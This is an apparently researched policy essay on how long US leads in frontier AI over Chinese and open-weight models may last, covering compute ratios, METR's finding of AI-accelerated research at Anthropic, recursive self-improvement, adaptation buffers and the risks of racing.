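Measures of adoption conflict even more than measures of ability. In July Mozilla reported that open models accounted for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4 per cent of revenue. NeuronFeed reports that open models now handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. But Business Standard (2026) cautions that closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use. A few companies running automated jobs can generate more tokens than a very large number of people asking questions.

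Mozilla's survey of more than 1,400 developers found that 51 per cent of organisations adopting open models got them into regular use, compared with 63 per cent for closed ones. The report attributes the difference to tools and trust rather than the models' ability. An American company could therefore keep its customers after an open model matched its own, while a criminal who needs no technical support could switch to the open model immediately.

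## How long a lead can last and what it is good for

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models two to nine months behind the best American ones. How that gap changes will depend on who has more compute, how fast methods improve, and how much of the leaders' work the followers can copy.

### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower has g^t times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R. Solving for t gives

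lead in years = log(R) ÷ log(g).

The table uses Rhodium Group's estimated ratios of 7 and 12 for American and Chinese compute in 2027. Tenfold growth a year is slightly slower than the trends MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, which multiply to about 13.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead with 7x the compute | Lead with 12x the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 months | 13 months |
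| 30-fold | 7 months | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 5 months | 6 months |

Extra compute lengthens a lead only slightly. With tenfold annual growth, increasing the leader's compute from 7 to 12 times the follower's adds three months, and doubling a ten-month lead would take 49 times the follower's compute.

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and put similar shares of their compute into their best models. If the leader's algorithms were three times as efficient, a 7x advantage in chips would become a 21x advantage in effective compute, and the lead would be 16 months. If China pooled several companies' chips for one training run while American companies kept theirs separate, a 7x national advantage in chips might shrink to a 2x advantage in the compute used for the largest run, and the lead might shrink to less than four months.

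The formula fits the recent past fairly well. The United States had about five times China's compute in 2024, which gives a lead of 8.4 months at tenfold annual growth. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months for 2023 to 2025. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the formula leaves out copying.

Faster progress shortens the lead in months even if the leader's models stay just as far ahead in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that general capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. If tenfold growth produces the 14 points a year seen on Epoch AI's index, a 7x compute advantage is worth about 12 points, however fast progress is. The follower needs ten months to gain 12 points at that pace and five months at twice the pace.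 An official who saw the lead fall from ten months to five might conclude that China was catching up, even though the gap was still 12 points and only the time to prepare had halved.

### Why a lead might grow

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that more compute lets a developer run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which make every chip more productive. It claimed that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off overseas data centres and curbed distillation. In its favourable scenario for 2028, China would not match a new American model until 2029 or 2030.

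Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls give the United States about 11 times China's compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is a lead of 12.5 months, so compute alone could deliver the lower end of the claim. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold advantage in effective compute, so US algorithms would also have to be about nine times as efficient as China's. Alternatively, the 11-fold advantage in compute would amount to a 24-month lead if China's effective compute grew only 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms alone provide about threefold growth, so Chinese developers would have to get almost no additional chips.

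A compute advantage probably does not produce better algorithms as reliably as Anthropic suggests. Barnett's study suggests that many algorithmic discoveries need few chips, although the advantage may help more in 2027, now that AI systems do part of the research.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because the measures it recommends would hold back its competitors. Its numbers are therefore worth checking, and the lower one is much better supported than the upper one.

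### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

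The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

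METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

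Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Researchers improve algorithms, which are only one part of effective compute, so algorithmic progress has to run perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for the labour increase needed today is tenfold.

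Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to the tenfold figure, although people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The tenfold figure is best treated as an illustration of how large the effect on researchers could be.

The finding's implications for the lead depend on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is eight months behind at the old pace. If only the leader doubles its speed, after a year it has made 24 months of old-pace progress and the follower has made 12, so the gap grows to 20 months. If both double their speed, the follower needs only four months to reach the leader's current level. METR's study of one company can't show which case applies.

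### Why a lead might shrink

Followers can avoid repeating the leader's research by reading its papers, hiring its engineers, distilling its models or stealing its methods. An efficient method takes the same compute to use, whoever discovered it. In the example with a 7x advantage in chips and a 3x advantage in algorithms, if the algorithms leaked, the lead would immediately fall from 16 months to 10. Theft of the weights would remove the lead for that model, although the thief would still have fewer chips to run it on or to train its successor.

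Diminishing returns to compute could also make a lead less valuable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose training budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both of them, so effective compute grows about 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for the meek developer. Under an ordinary scaling law, the gap in loss is

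gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α),

where C₀ is the compute that both start with and t is the number of years since then. With the paper's main values for the constants, the gap is 0.12 after one year, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and falls to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending more than $300 million on a model that predicts text only slightly better than the $1,000 one.

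The meek developer still falls further behind in time, even as the difference in loss shrinks. After ten years, its model is only as good as the leader's was after about five. The paper's argument is therefore about how much a lead is worth.

The timing is uncertain, because with an older estimate of the scaling law the gap peaks after about ten years instead of three. Gundlach and colleagues also found mixed evidence in real models. Cheap models had closed much of the gap with the best ones on a test of knowledge, but when the researchers compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that aren't in human text, or to competition between AI systems.

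Their follow-up with Fogelson and Brown shows that the answer depends on what people measure. If a score has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, everyone whose compute keeps growing will eventually approach it and the gap will close. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute and has no maximum, the gap between a developer whose compute grows 14-fold a year and one whose compute grows 3.9-fold will keep widening. The length of task that a model can complete seems to be more like the second kind of score. Two models may both complete nearly all one-hour tasks while only one can complete month-long tasks.

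Many dangerous abilities, such as following a known laboratory protocol, require only a fixed level of capability, so export controls can only delay access to them. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, each side needs to be better than the other. The chess program on a cheap phone can beat any human player, but it will still lose to a stronger program. A lasting advantage in compute could therefore matter for much longer in cyber conflict between states than in stopping an amateur from making a pathogen.

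### Would self-improvement make a lead decisive?

A lead would be decisive if rivals could no longer close it, or if the leader could impose its will before they did. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes ordinary code to AI that builds its successors without help. It thinks the crucial question is whether the far end of that spectrum gives the frontrunner a decisive advantage or whether the effects arrive gradually.

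Self-improvement could turn a modest lead into a very large one even if the number of months never changed. Suppose a Chinese developer follows exactly the same path as an American one, eight months later, and speeds up only when its own models are good enough to do research. At the original pace, the Chinese developer is eight months of progress behind. When the American developer is moving twice as fast, it makes 16 months of progress at the original pace in eight months, and at ten times the pace it makes more than six years' worth.

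Cotra warns that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each improvement in AI must speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. METR's finding makes this more plausible than it was a year ago. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But one year of faster progress could reflect either an explosion or a single step up to a steady, faster pace.

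Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that present systems can do the whole job. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This is consistent with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. But much of AI research has checkable answers, such as whether a change lowers the loss, so agents that write poor papers could still speed it up considerably.

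A large lead in capability may also not become a lead in power. To gain power from its models, a government has to use them in its army, factories and laboratories, and Anthropic concedes that China could offset weaker models by adopting them faster. A rival that expected to lose for good would also have a strong reason to steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres where it runs, so the leader would need good security for its lead to be decisive.

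### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from tests that measure the gap between American and Chinese models in points as well as months. If compute and self-improvement are compounding, the gap in points should grow every few months on tests that neither side has saturated. If copying and diminishing returns outweigh them, it should shrink. If the gap stays the same in points but falls in months, both sides are improving faster.

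Public models are a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. Mowshowitz thinks that the progress of Anthropic's released models could be explained by a single jump with Mythos, and that the general acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. Leads measured from release dates could therefore stay flat while the gap between companies' internal models widened. Evaluators working inside several developers could compare internal models on the same private tests, and METR could repeat its Anthropic study at OpenAI and Google to see whether followers speed up as well.

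A regulator could also track the difference in efficiency between American and Chinese algorithms. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate their training compute. An American developer could calculate how much compute its own methods would need to produce a model of the same quality, and tell the regulator confidentially. If that amount fell from a third of the Chinese figure to a tenth over a year, Anthropic's claim that compute buys better algorithms would look much stronger.

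The controls on rented chips will provide another test in 2027. If they work and Chinese developers still keep pace, copying and good engineering matter more than compute. A growing gap would be harder to interpret, because the new defences against distillation could also have caused it.

### What the time is good for

A lead over open-weight models gives the public time to prepare. The usual alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors indefinitely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers that unrealistic and potentially authoritarian in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She would rather make good use of "adaptation buffers", a term she introduced in 2025. An adaptation buffer is the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible, according to Cognitive Revolution's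 *Helen Toner*.

The comparison with nuclear weapons supports her view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium gave governments a physical bottleneck to control. A ban on an AI ability would probably cost more to enforce each year, because the compute needed to achieve that ability keeps falling.

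In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what people could do with the time a lead gives them. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks, this could mean making attacks riskier to launch, fixing vulnerable software, and keeping backups so that a hospital can recover quickly. They recommend repeatedly identifying risks, developing responses and carrying them out, and they consider a society more resilient the better it can do this.

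Even a short buffer can give some organisations time to fix many software flaws. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. A large organisation with good engineers can make such repairs in weeks, but a small water company that relies on old equipment may need years, and it will still be exposed when an open model has the same abilities.

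Adapting to biological threats is usually slower. A health agency has to buy protective equipment, improve ventilation or build vaccine factories, and a better AI model can't speed up the construction much. If open models trail by four to eight months, most of this work has to start before anyone demonstrates the dangerous ability. A government that waits for the demonstration will have used up much of the buffer by the time it agrees on a budget.

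Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they think people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This slowness protects society in some ways, because it limits how quickly anyone can use a new ability, but it also delays defenders. They accept that slowing AI down can gain valuable time, but they object when the goal becomes preserving existing institutions, because many of those institutions need reform to cope.

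Governments would also need a way to tell whether they were becoming more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes adapting methods that researchers already use for natural hazards. An assessor would specify a shock, such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the capacities that should help a society cope with it, then choose indicators of those capacities. Such an index would be rough, but even a count of hospitals that can restore their systems from backups would be more useful than knowing only how long the lead is.

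A leader can also use its lead to slow down. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if its safety and security work is not far enough along by January. Six weeks is about a seventh of a ten-month lead over China, but it could be half or more of a lead over another American company. The newspaper also describes investor pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks earlier, and they had since dipped below their offer price.

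Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, even a 12x compute advantage would give the United States a lead of only about 13 months, so American developers would have to use nearly all of it to slow down for one year. At thirtyfold growth, the lead would last nine months. A longer slowdown would therefore need either an agreement with China or a much larger lead than current controls are likely to produce.

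### Does pursuing a lead make AI more dangerous?

Critics worry that governments that treat AI as a contest will push developers to move faster. If officials in both countries believe that a few months could settle the outcome, they will be reluctant to delay a model for more testing. They will be even more reluctant if they believe that AI self-improvement will make a lead decisive, because they would expect no second chance if they lost.

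Anthropic replies that a close race is more dangerous because it pressures companies to skip precautions and makes governments hesitate to regulate, whereas a comfortable lead allows both to be more careful. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, so it would be riskier for them to lead. It also believes that China will negotiate more seriously about safety if the United States is well ahead.

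This reply is reasonable as far as China is concerned, but export controls don't address competition among American companies. The top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands about every three or four months. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival will feel nearly the same pressure whether China is six months behind or 18. To turn a national lead into more careful development, the United States would also need rules that bind all its leading developers. The effect on negotiations is also uncertain, since Beijing might respond to a weak position in talks by investing more in catching up.

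A lead also concentrates power. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few organisations have much better models than everyone else. Regulators can focus on those few organisations, and safety researchers can study powerful models before they become common, but those organisations can also use the period to gain influence. Fogelson and colleagues add that where more compute always brings a useful advantage, the owners of that compute could keep their influence and dictate the terms on which others use AI.

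Anthropic responds that somebody will lead, and that democracies are less likely than the Chinese government to use AI for repression. This is a fair reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to trust the few companies, or the one government, that would hold it. Courts, legislatures and independent evaluators can limit how a company or government uses its lead, provided they learn about its internal models early enough. Giving hospitals, software maintainers and allied governments early access to the models would spread some of the benefit without releasing the weights.

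Wider access also has risks. Fogelson and colleagues note that if many groups have powerful models, the outcome may depend on the least safe model in use or on the average one. If a single badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe, keeping the number of leaders small would be safer, but if well-behaved systems can defend against the others, having many of them would help. The first case seems more likely for engineered pathogens and the second for ordinary cyberattacks, where defenders can share repairs widely.

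The United States has never settled which of these purposes its export controls serve. Toner told Wiblin in a podcast interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about their goal, partly because politicians could agree on hurting China without deciding what success would look like. If the goal is to gain time for defence, officials can set targets for repaired software or stockpiled equipment and ease the controls once they have met them. A policy of permanent superiority has no obvious stopping point, so China would have good reason to assume that the controls will continue.
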